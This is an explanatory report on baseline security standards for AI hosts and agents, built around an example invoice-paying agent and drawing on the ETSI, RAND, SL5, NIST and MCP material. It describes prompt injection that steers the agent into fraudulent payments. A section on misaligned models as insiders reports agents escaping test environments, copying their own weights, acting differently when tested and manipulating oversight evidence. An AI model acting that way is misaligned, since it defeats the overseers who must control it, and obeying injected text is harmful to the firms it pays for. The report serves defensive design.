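# Minimum security standards for computers that run AI and for AI agents that act on outside systems

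## What a minimum security standard is, and what it must cover here

A minimum security standard, or baseline, is a list of security requirements that every system of a given kind must meet. Each safeguard on the list, such as multi-factor login or encrypted storage, is called a control. Baselines exist for office networks, shops that take card payments and household gadgets. Europe has also had one for AI since December 2025, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of the bodies that write standards for the European Union.

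AI adds two kinds of system that need such a list. An AI host is the set of computers, networks and supporting software that store, train or run a model. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let its output act on other systems, for example by sending a message, running code, changing a record or spending money. An attacker generally has to break into a host to steal from it, but an agent can do harm without a break-in, using access that its owner deliberately gave it.

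### Standards, guidance and law

*Writing World Class Standards*, ETSI's handbook for the people who draft its documents, describes a standard as a collection of the minimum requirements for a thing to work alongside other things, satisfy regulations and operate safely. It also reprints the EU's legal definition, under which a standard is a technical specification from a recognised body "with which compliance is not compulsory". Ignoring a standard is therefore not in itself illegal. Any compulsion comes from outside the document, when a customer writes the standard into a contract or a law relies on it. The EU has a formal process for linking laws to standards. A directive states an essential requirement in very broad terms (ETSI's example is that equipment shall not injure its user), and the European Commission asks a standards body for the technical detail. A manufacturer that follows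 the resulting "harmonised standard" can then claim to comply with the directive.

Guidance sets no requirements, so an organisation cannot fail it. ETSI bans the word "shall" from its guides and reports, along with any other wording that would imply a requirement. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is guidance. It recommends dozens of practices, including human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, but leaves each organisation to decide which of its actions are high-impact. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that lets an agent pay its bills has probably already gone beyond that advice, but no assessor will check whether it has.

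### "Shall" and "should"

In an ETSI standard, the verb shows how binding a sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to meet the standard has to fulfil. "Should" marks a recommendation, which ETSI expects people to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. "May" gives permission. ETSI does not let its drafters write "must", but other bodies use it to mean the same as "shall".

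ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the baseline for connected toys, door locks, cameras and televisions, contains both requirements and recommendations. Its best-known requirement addresses manufacturers' practice of shipping every unit with the same login, such as "admin, admin". Once a device has left its factory state, each password must be unique to that device or chosen by the user. A manufacturer that skips a recommendation must record a justification, which an assessor or a retailer may one day ask to see. An earlier version had 33 requirements and 35 recommendations, so manufacturers could skip more than half of its provisions if they justified doing so. ETSI expects to turn recommendations into requirements as products improve. It says the baseline protects against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses and does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated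 attacks.

The British counterpart for office IT is *Cyber Essentials* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It groups its requirements under five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. The update rule shows how exact a baseline can be. An organisation must install an update within 14 days of release if the vendor rates the flaw critical or high-risk, if the flaw scores 7 or more on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, or if the vendor gives no severity. The NCSC calls this deadline a compromise, because a longer wait would be a serious risk and a shorter one may be impractical. It strongly recommends the same deadline for all other updates. It also highly recommends backups but does not require them, so a certified company could still lose data permanently if a disk fails.

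An applicant for Cyber Essentials submits its whole IT infrastructure, or a clearly bounded and separately managed part of it, and cannot leave out staff devices or cloud services. Custom-built components of web applications are out of scope, and for these the NCSC points to good development practice instead. That exclusion matters for AI because much of the software around an agent is custom-built. ISMS.online describes two levels of checking: a self-assessment questionnaire and, for the "Plus" certificate, a hands-on technical audit of the same controls.

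A "shall" requirement is not much use if nobody can check whether it has been met. ETSI gives its drafters the example of equipment that shall respond "immediately" to a message. No test can settle whether it does until the word is replaced with a time limit, such as "within 30ms". In another ETSI example, "the bitstreams shall be aggregated" leaves unclear which component must do the work, whereas "the multiplexer shall aggregate the bitstreams" names it. Unclear responsibility is a large part of the problem with agents. "Payments of 5,000 euros or more shall be refused" might be a duty of the model, of the software around it or of the bank, and each would need a very different test.

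### The example: a firm with an invoice agent

For example, a firm of 200 people might run an open-weight model on its own server with eight GPUs. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learned in training. An agent built on this model might read 500 supplier emails a day, look up the suppliers' accounts and pay invoices below 5,000 euros.

If each of a day's 500 emails led to one payment just under the 5,000-euro limit, the firm would lose nearly 2.5 million euros before the next morning. The loss could be larger, because nothing in the set-up so far stops one email from causing two payments.

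Under ETSI's AI baseline, the firm is a "System Operator" because it deploys a model within its own infrastructure. If it also adapted the model or built the agent, it is also a "Developer" and takes on both sets of duties. Suppose the firm already meets every requirement of Cyber Essentials. Its server is patched and behind a firewall, and staff log in to cloud services with a second factor. These controls are worth having, but at most they restrict which applications the agent's account can open. They do not restrict whom the agent pays once it is inside the payment application. The firm needs one baseline that covers both the server and the agent.

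### The host

The eight GPUs are accelerators, processors built to do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. While the model runs, its weights sit in the GPUs' own memory. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, or 25 per GPU if the server spreads them evenly. That memory also holds the data the model is processing, which for this firm means supplier emails and bank details.

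The inference server is the program that loads the weights, accepts text over the network and returns the model's output. Like other software, it will have flaws sooner or later. If it does not check who is sending a request, anyone who can reach its network address can use the model.

The standard must also cover the model files. These include the weights, a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model processes, and configuration files, such as a template for joining instructions and messages into one input. Someone who alters any of these can change the agent's behaviour without changing the firm's code. For an open-weight model, tampering is a bigger worry than theft, since a thief could download the original for free. This changes if the firm has trained the model further on its own records. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components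 they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which the firm can use to check that it received what the developer published.

The supporting services are easy to overlook: the operating system, GPU drivers, storage, remote administration, logs, and the store of passwords and keys the agent uses to access other systems. An attacker who wants money has more use for the payment system's key than for the model, and the logs may well contain a copy of every invoice.

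### One tool call, from output to payment and back

The harness is the ordinary software between the model and the outside world. It feeds the model its input, carries out its tool calls and can refuse them. Many harnesses communicate with tools through an open format called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The steps below follow Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls.

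Before any email arrives, the harness requests a list of available tools from each tool server. The list includes each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The harness then combines this list, the firm's instructions and the text of one email into the model's input. The inference server runs the model on this input, and the model outputs text, such as a request to pay an invoice. This output is only a string of characters, so no money moves until another program acts on the request.

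This is where the harness can step in. It can check that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema, that the amount is below 5,000 euros and that the supplier is in the ledger. It can also hold the payment for a person to approve. MCP gives the job of enforcing security policy and consent to the process that contains the client connections. (The specification calls that process the "host", which has nothing to do with an AI host in the sense above.) If the harness lets the call through, it sends the payment server a message like this one:

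```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier_id": "S-0417",
      "invoice_no": "2026-1183",
      "amount_eur": 1840
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries the protocol version and some details of the client program, but not the email. The payment server cannot retrieve an earlier conversation either, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions in its July version and each request is now handled independently. The server can check the sender's credentials and the arguments, but it cannot determine whether a genuine invoice or a fraudster's sentence led to the request, since both would produce the same message.

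The server makes the payment and sends back a result, usually text with a flag that marks errors. The harness adds this to the model's input and runs the model again, and the model produces either another tool call or a final answer. The Model Context Protocol recommends also passing a failed call's error message to the model, so that it can correct the arguments and retry. Outside text therefore enters the model's input with the email and again with every result.

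Prompt injection is text that someone plants in what a model reads to make the model follow their instructions instead of its user's. The text can be in a supplier's email or in the result of a tool call.

MCP requires tool servers to validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs (each is a "MUST"). It only recommends, with a "SHOULD", almost everything on the harness's side, including the confirmation prompt before a sensitive operation, the log of tool use and a human who can refuse tool calls. A harness can therefore pay invoices without asking anyone for approval and still conform to the protocol. That is defensible in a specification whose main purpose is to let programs communicate, but the firm's own baseline has to make some of these recommendations mandatory.

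### A component with no written specification

Security controls for ordinary software depend on comparing what a program does with a written description of what it should do. For example, the programmers of the payment server decided that an amount must be a number. If a tester sends a word instead and the server accepts it, that is a bug, which a patch can fix. Even the Cyber Essentials rule that only approved applications may run relies on the person approving a program being able to find out what it is for.

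The model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. No document specifies what it should do with each possible email, and nobody can read its weights as they would read such a document. A matching hash proves that the model file is genuine, but doesn't show how the model will handle a new email. Testing it once doesn't show this reliably either, because an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out.

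The firm's instructions to the model, such as to pay only invoices that match an order and never change a supplier's bank details, record what the firm wants, but they do not determine what the model does in the way that source code determines what the payment server does. The model receives them as input in the same stream of text as the supplier's email, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of a goal.

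ETSI's AI baseline has this problem. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". By the standards of ETSI's own handbook, "withstand" has the same defect as "immediately", because it leaves unclear which attacks count and how many may succeed before the system fails. A companion document on conformance assessment is meant to help with such questions. But ETSI also cautions that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls, a candid admission that makes the baseline awkward to use as a pass-or-fail test.

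The firm can make the requirement testable by applying it to the harness instead of the model. A competent tester could check "the harness shall refuse any payment to a bank account that is not in the supplier ledger" in an afternoon, whereas nobody knows how to test "the model shall not pay fraudulent invoices". The harness requirement covers much less, though, because a supplier already in the ledger who sends a false invoice for 4,900 euros will still get the money.

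## Choosing which attackers the standard must stop

The people who write a baseline must decide what to protect, and from whom, before they write its requirements. For a system that runs AI, the assets include at least the model weights, the data users send to the model, the credentials that open other systems, and the ability to act. The ability to act is easy to forget because it can't be copied like the others. A fraudster who gets the invoice agent to pay the wrong account steals money without taking a model or a password.

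Different assets can need protection from different attackers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI laboratory that defends its model weights against foreign intelligence agencies but its training techniques only against opportunistic hackers, because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

### RAND's five levels

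That example uses a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, an American research organisation, consulted about 30 security and AI experts and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. The security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describe a system that should withstand one of these classes.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Comparable effort | Budget for one operation |
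|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
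| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a crime syndicate, but they already have access. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment.

To decide which safeguards belong at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts scored how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND generally placed a safeguard at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1, then adjusted each level's list with the experts. The scores describe a single operation, and repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds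 is 64%.

SL1 measures are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor login. SL2 requires the organisation to keep weights on servers, not laptops, and to bring in outside reviewers. At SL3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the organisation needs two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

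The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The measures for the higher levels are therefore informed guesses. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

AI is also changing which attackers belong in which class. RAND defined the classes by comparison, so an operation counts as SL3-grade if it matches what ten professionals could do in several months, even if fewer people carry it out. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a lone criminal with a good model can match those ten professionals, the definitions still hold, but a firm that chose SL2 two years ago may need to reconsider that choice.

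The gap is bigger for agents, because RAND looked only at theft of weights and left out prompt injection unless it makes a system run code. An amateur with no budget can send a malicious supplier email, and it goes straight to a program that can already make payments. If the injection works, the amateur has an insider's access, which RAND places two levels higher. A baseline for agents can use RAND's attacker levels, but it can't assume that weak attackers will lack inside access.

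### How the choice of attacker changes a control

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to turn one of these levels into requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that drew on security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government. Their draft is an overlay, meaning an adapted version of an existing catalogue, in this case SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls in SP 800-53 have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The draft reprints each control it uses, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance for SL5, so organisations that already follow the NIST catalogue can see exactly what is new.

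Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, and leaves a blank for which actions. The SL5 draft points to operations on the protected models and the cryptographic keys that guard them. At least one of the two approvers for any operation on the weights must hold the highest of five internal clearances. The invoice firm could fill the blank with "changes to a supplier's bank details". That would be a sensible rule against fraud, and two people in the accounts department could follow it without any clearance.

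Control SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent the "exfiltration", or smuggling out, of information, which is about as hard to test as ETSI's "withstand". The SL5 draft adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosed network that holds the weights. A tester can check this limit by timing a transfer. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With a hardware limit of one megabit per second, the same copy would take about six months, even if nobody noticed the theft, and the connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second.

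The draft lets each organisation choose the number, though, so two laboratories could comply with very different limits. It also assumes that a model is much larger than the output people need from it. RAND's experts had disagreed sharply about this kind of limit. Some called it extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought it would badly disrupt legitimate work and fail to stop thieves.

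For buildings, control PE-2(3) restricts who may enter without an escort. The SL5 draft allows this only for people with the highest clearance and requires two authorised people to be present at all times, whereas a firm worried about burglars would lock the server room.

The first revision covers only measures with long lead times. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, and some of the groundwork takes years. Security features can't be added to an accelerator after delivery, and chip makers must include them before the design is final, so control SA-4 requires laboratories to write them into their purchase contracts. Shielded buildings and a staff-vetting programme also take a long time. The revision omits most of the other controls required for SL5, so a laboratory could meet every requirement in it and still fall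 well short of SL5.

### What the EU and the developers ask for

Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and physical infrastructure. The code does not name a RAND level, but each developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The developer may phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

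RAND's third class of attackers covers criminals and insiders, so SL3 is a fair reading of the minimum. The *Safety Security Framework* published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, sets "at least RAND SL3". For the strongest models, a foreign state is surely an "expected" attacker too, but the Code initially leaves that judgement to the developer.

Developers also publish their own frameworks, and at least one prominent framework has become less binding. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, tied each level of model capability to a fixed set of safeguards. The company committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Anthropic replaced that scheme in February 2026.

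Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's own plan for those models doesn't include SL4. For the weapons case, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and for automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and complete logs of its internal AI development. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set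 the pace.

Its competitors had promised less in 2025, according to Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's levels. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework did not commit to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic have since contributed to the SL5 draft, but contributing does not oblige either company to adopt it.

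### The model as a possible attacker

Lists of attackers used to contain only people and organisations. Thiergart and colleagues add AI models that an attacker has compromised or that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to another computer, and their draft classes it as a distinct kind of insider threat. This threat is now plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

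A model can also act like a careless insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal secrets to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. This can happen without any bad intent if the assistant has more access than the person using it.

Many insider controls depend on facts about people. The SL5 draft calls for background forms, interviews with references, reports of foreign contacts and restrictions on what staff do after they leave. A model has no past employers to interview and no career. Developers can test its behaviour before giving it access, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model that recognises a test might behave differently.

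Controls on access carry over much better. A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending it. The SL5 draft lets models write and run research experiments without full human review of the code, but only in confined environments with few privileges, away from the weights. Cutting a network off from the internet is less effective against the model, because the model is inside the network by design.

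Two-person approval relies on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake or take the same bribe. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so a text that deceives one will probably deceive the other. A baseline that allows AI approvers should therefore count two copies of a model as one approver and require a person to give the other approval for the most damaging actions.

Monitoring has a similar problem. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". People alone probably couldn't read that many logs. But Anthropic warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence people use to judge how dangerous the models are. The draft SL5 standard does not settle this. It argues that defences against states largely overlap with defences against a misaligned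 model, and it leaves measures specific to the model for later revisions.

### One floor for everyone, or tiers

A standard can set the same requirements for every system or stricter ones for systems that could do more harm. RAND noticed that general security frameworks had moved from fixed levels towards letting each organisation define its own needs. This lets organisations fit their security to their circumstances, but they can end up with very different ideas of what good security is. A fixed list is easier to check and compare, but it can draw attention away from threats specific to one system.

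The economic argument for a common minimum standard is that markets will not provide enough security by themselves. Nevo points out that a company bears only part of the damage when someone steals or tampers with its model. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind rivals that do not. If all of them have to meet the same standard, none falls behind by meeting it.

Expense and operational burden limit how high that floor can be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the first two levels as good practice that adds little operational burden. They expect noticeable constraints at the third level, and at the fourth and fifth they expect security to change how an organisation works, with isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. An invoice-processing firm could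 not meet a floor that high, and a floor low enough for the firm to meet would leave a frontier laboratory open to foreign intelligence agencies.

Tiers concentrate spending where the potential harm is greatest, but someone has to measure capability first. Tests sometimes miss some of what a model can do, which is one reason the Code requires developers to add a safety margin when they assess risk. The results can also come too late, because better protection doesn't help once a thief has copied the weights. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

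The other dispute is about speed. Strict isolation slows research, and under the SL5 draft it might rule out training one model across several distant sites, because large transfers between weight stores would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Nevo proposes developing the tools and buildings now and deciding later whether to use them, which would not in itself slow AI progress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also argues for preparing early, and warns that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. However, these defences would not stop any attackers until companies used them, and competitive pressure gives companies a reason to keep delaying.

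A low minimum with stricter tiers above it seems best. SL2 is a reasonable minimum for AI hosts that hold anything worth protecting, since experts broadly agree on what it contains and it adds little to daily work. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), a plan for AI versions of its control catalogue, similarly assumes that an organisation has already implemented NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems.

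An agent's tier should depend on what it has permission to do, not only on its model's capability. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is weaker than one anyone can download, and it ends for any model once its developer publishes the weights. That is sensible as a rule about theft, but applied to agents, it would require no protection for the invoice firm's system, which can pay out nearly 2.5 million euros a day.

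### Placing the firm and the laboratory

Theft of the weights hardly matters for the invoice firm, because its model is public and RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of such a model. But any weights the firm has trained further on its own records need as much protection as the records.

The emails and bank details would interest an opportunistic hacker, so SL2 is a reasonable target for protecting them. The ability to make payments is worth more to an attacker. A possible theft of 2.5 million euros would repay even a million-dollar operation, which is at the top of RAND's SL3 class of attackers. That class also includes a dishonest employee in accounts. But the full list of SL3 measures, which includes elite outside testers and regular searches of the premises for hidden devices, would be far too much for a firm of 200 people. The firm would do better to limit how much a thief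 could take. If the payment server blocked payments above a total of 20,000 euros a day, a ten-person gang that worked for months would probably lose money on a single day's theft. The firm could then aim for SL2 overall and add a few SL3 measures against insiders, such as a second approval for new bank details. The agent would have to be unable to change the daily limit, and someone would have to check the payments every day, or a thief could keep taking 20,000 euros a day.

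A frontier laboratory can't shrink its main asset, the model weights, in this way. If its models could help design new biological weapons or automate AI research, the weights need at least SL4. The SL5 draft is meant for a laboratory close to fully automated AI research. The laboratory's training techniques may need a different level, and its own invoice agent needs much the same security measures as the firm's.

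SL5 would also restrict how the laboratory makes money. The draft bans all external connections to the network that holds the protected models, so the laboratory could use those models for its own research but not serve them to customers over the internet from there. In 2024, RAND called for research into specialised hardware that would let companies do both.

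## Building on existing security standards

Once a firm has decided which attackers to stop, it can take most of the controls it needs from an existing catalogue. SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue behind the SL5 draft, contains more than a thousand controls and "enhancements" (optional extras that strengthen a control). Auditors know how to assess them, and many organisations already have a good share of them in place. But NIST wrote the catalogue with programmed software in mind, so some of the controls make little sense for a model until they are rewritten.

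### How to make an overlay

The first step is to choose a catalogue. A long one like SP 800-53 gives more to adapt, while a short one like Cyber Essentials is easier to check. ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, gives organisations more freedom to choose their safeguards, and they sometimes omit basic ones. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), carried out for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included 53 organisations that had an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls.

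The next step is to decide which controls to keep. NIST (2026) described a method in its outline of an overlay for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify things). NIST starts from its own list of known attacks on AI and matches each attack to the controls that would counter it. It marks which of those controls an organisation should already have under the moderate-impact baseline, then tailors the selected controls to the use case. Each entry lists the attacks that the control addresses, so a firm that isn't exposed to any of them can drop the control.

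Some controls also leave details for each organisation to decide. Control RA-5 requires organisations to scan their systems for known flaws but lets them choose how often. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation chooses. The last of these still leaves the frequency open, so one firm could scan every week and another every three years. Requiring scans "at least every seven days" would set a clear minimum for the invoice firm.

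The last step is to add what the catalogue lacks. NIST has asked reviewers to point out gaps, including controls missing from SP 800-53.

The outline has eleven worked entries and names nearly 50 more candidates. Six of the eleven go beyond the moderate baseline. However, NIST sets a parameter in only one of them and never changes the wording of the requirement. The rest of the tailoring is in the "discussion", explanatory text that organisations can use as they see fit. This text helps an engineer who wants to apply a control well, but it gives an assessor almost nothing new to test.

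### Least privilege for the invoice agent

The least privilege control, AC-6, shows how much rewriting a control can need before it suits an agent. It requires organisations to give users, and processes acting for users, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. It has no blanks to fill in. In its discussion of the control for predictive AI, NIST explains that it covers AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and inference service its own identity and restricting it to particular data, model files and computing resources. The stated aim is to make the model available only to authorised people, but for the invoice firm, what the model itself can reach matters more.

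The firm's version could read:

1. The payment server shall accept only two kinds of request from the agent's account: looking up a supplier and paying an invoice.
2. The payment server shall refuse a payment from that account if the amount is 5,000 euros or more, if it would take the day's total above 20,000 euros, if the receiving bank account is not in the supplier ledger, or if the firm has already paid that invoice.
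3. The agent's account shall have no permission to change the supplier ledger, the limits above or its own access.
4. The mail server shall let the agent's account read the invoice mailbox and do nothing else.
5. The head of accounts shall review these permissions every 90 days, and before anyone connects a new tool to the agent.

Each line names who or what has to act. A tester could check the first four with a few forged requests, and the fifth by asking for the dated reviews. The second line also prevents an invoice from being paid twice.

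The firm would be unlikely to write rules this detailed for a clerk. A clerk's account might be able to pay any supplier any amount, because the firm trusts the clerk to notice an odd invoice, and the clerk could be fired for carelessness. The firm can't rely on the agent's judgment or on the threat of dismissal, so it has to limit the agent's payments. These limits make the agent less useful. An invoice from a new supplier has to wait until a person adds the supplier to the ledger, and on a busy day the 20,000-euro cap will block genuine payments.

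### A close reading of ETSI's AI baseline

ETSI's baseline for AI systems comes closest to a finished standard that the firm could adopt whole. It has 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life. ETSI published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

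| Phase | Principles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1 to 4 | Staff awareness, system design, threats and risks, human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5 to 9 | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing |
| Secure deployment | 10 | Communication with users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11 and 12 | Updates, monitoring |
| Secure end of life | 13 | Disposal of data and models |

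Nine of ETSI's 13 principles cover the two phases before deployment. Only one covers deployment, when an agent starts spending money, and it is mostly about telling users how the system will handle their data and where it may fail.

The principles contain 72 provisions, 49 of which include a requirement (a "shall"), but some of the safeguards an agent needs most are only recommendations. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but ETSI only recommends that they analyse the logs. It also only recommends building in the means for human oversight, making sure the operator can restore a known good state, and using independent security testers. The invoice firm could therefore meet every requirement without anyone reading the logs or overseeing the payments.

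ETSI divides most duties among developers, system operators and "data custodians", who control the permissions and integrity of the data. The invoice firm's accounts department would be a data custodian because it keeps the supplier ledger. Developers must tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. Prompt injection is one such threat, so the model's developer should warn the firm's IT team about it, and the IT team should warn the accounts staff.

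This chain can easily break when the model is open-weight, because its publisher may not know who has downloaded it. ETSI acknowledges that some of the developers' provisions are "less applicable" to open-source models. It requires operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. If the model is poorly documented or secured, they must also justify their choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. A firm of 200 people would probably have to pay someone else to do the evaluations.

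This scheme barely covers the suppliers. They are not end-users, because they don't use the system. ETSI has another group called "affected entities", but oddly defines it as people and technologies that AI systems do not directly affect. That would exclude a supplier whose money goes to a fraudster, who is directly affected. Even if ETSI meant to include such people, it only recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

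The rule on publishing hashes is one of the easiest provisions to check. An assessor can download a model, compute its hash and compare it with the published one. At 500 megabytes a second, this takes less than seven minutes for a 200-gigabyte model, and any two assessors will get the same answer. But ETSI does not specify a hash algorithm or where to publish the hash. An attacker who can replace a model on a download site may also be able to replace the hash displayed next to it. An overlay could fix this by naming an algorithm, such as SHA-256, and requiring the developer to sign the hash with a cryptographic key.

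There is no such test for the requirement to design systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes by giving it specially crafted inputs. An assessor who took the provision literally would have to fail a system if one attack in a million succeeded, and probably no current model would pass. If the assessor instead accepted a document describing the system's defences, almost any system could pass.

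None of the 72 provisions mentions agents or indirect prompt injection, although ETSI's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk. Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to covering agents. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its functions require, and to assess the risks of those permissions. This least-privilege rule clearly applies to the invoice agent, but the agent's function is to pay invoices, so the firm could argue that permission to pay any amount to any account is "required for functionality". ETSI sets no rules on spending limits, approval of individual actions or how to stop a misbehaving agent. The firm could meet 5.1.2-6 with its own version of AC-6, which would be much stricter than ETSI requires.

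### NIST's overlays and other unfinished work

NIST plans five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. According to NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as of 20 October 2026 the only draft of any kind was the January outline of the predictive AI overlay, so neither agent overlay had a draft.

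The work is behind schedule. NIST first planned to publish a first draft for comment early in its 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, it moved the target to that year's third quarter, which ended in June. Under the January timetable, the last volume of the series will cover both kinds of agent, and the whole series is due in 2027 if resources allow. A firm whose agent already pays invoices can't sensibly wait that long.

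In October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September told US federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five planned overlays have not changed, and they still cover ordinary uses of AI. The predictive overlay, for example, is meant for uses such as forecasting when a machine will need maintenance and screening job applications. NIST did not alter its earlier documents, so both names remain in use.

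SP 800-218A, another NIST publication, is for companies that build generative models. It extends NIST's framework for secure software development, identifies the parts of a model that matter most for security, and describes good practices for protecting them. NIST wants to map these practices to controls in SP 800-53 if it has the resources. The invoice firm, which didn't build its model, could use SP 800-218A as a list of questions for a supplier.

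NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. It follows the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. An outcome describes a result that an organisation should achieve, whereas a control describes something it should do, so the Profile is better suited to planning than to a pass-or-fail test. NIST has renamed it the *Cyber SI Profile* and is still reviewing comments.

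OWASP, an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, has got further. It has released version 1.0 of its *AI Security Verification Standard* and locked the text, so a contract can refer to a fixed version. The requirements cover risks specific to AI and leave general application security to other standards. OWASP wrote them so that an assessor can verify each one by testing, inspection or audit, which makes them a useful source of wording for an overlay. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced an Agent Control Standard. OWASP's documents lack the official standing of a European Standard, but customers can still write them into contracts.

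### Which controls carry over

Most existing security controls for the host apply unchanged to computers that run AI. Disk encryption, for example, works the same way whether the disk holds model weights or payroll records. Firewalls, multi-factor login, backups, locked server rooms and updates to the operating system and GPU drivers also need no special version for AI. The firm can copy the requirement and the test for each of these controls from an existing catalogue.

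Other controls have the same purpose as before but need a new interpretation.

| Control | Usual meaning | Added meaning for a model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Limit the functions an account can use | Limit amounts, recipients and number of actions too |
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Record approved software and settings | Record the weights, tokenizer and instructions too |
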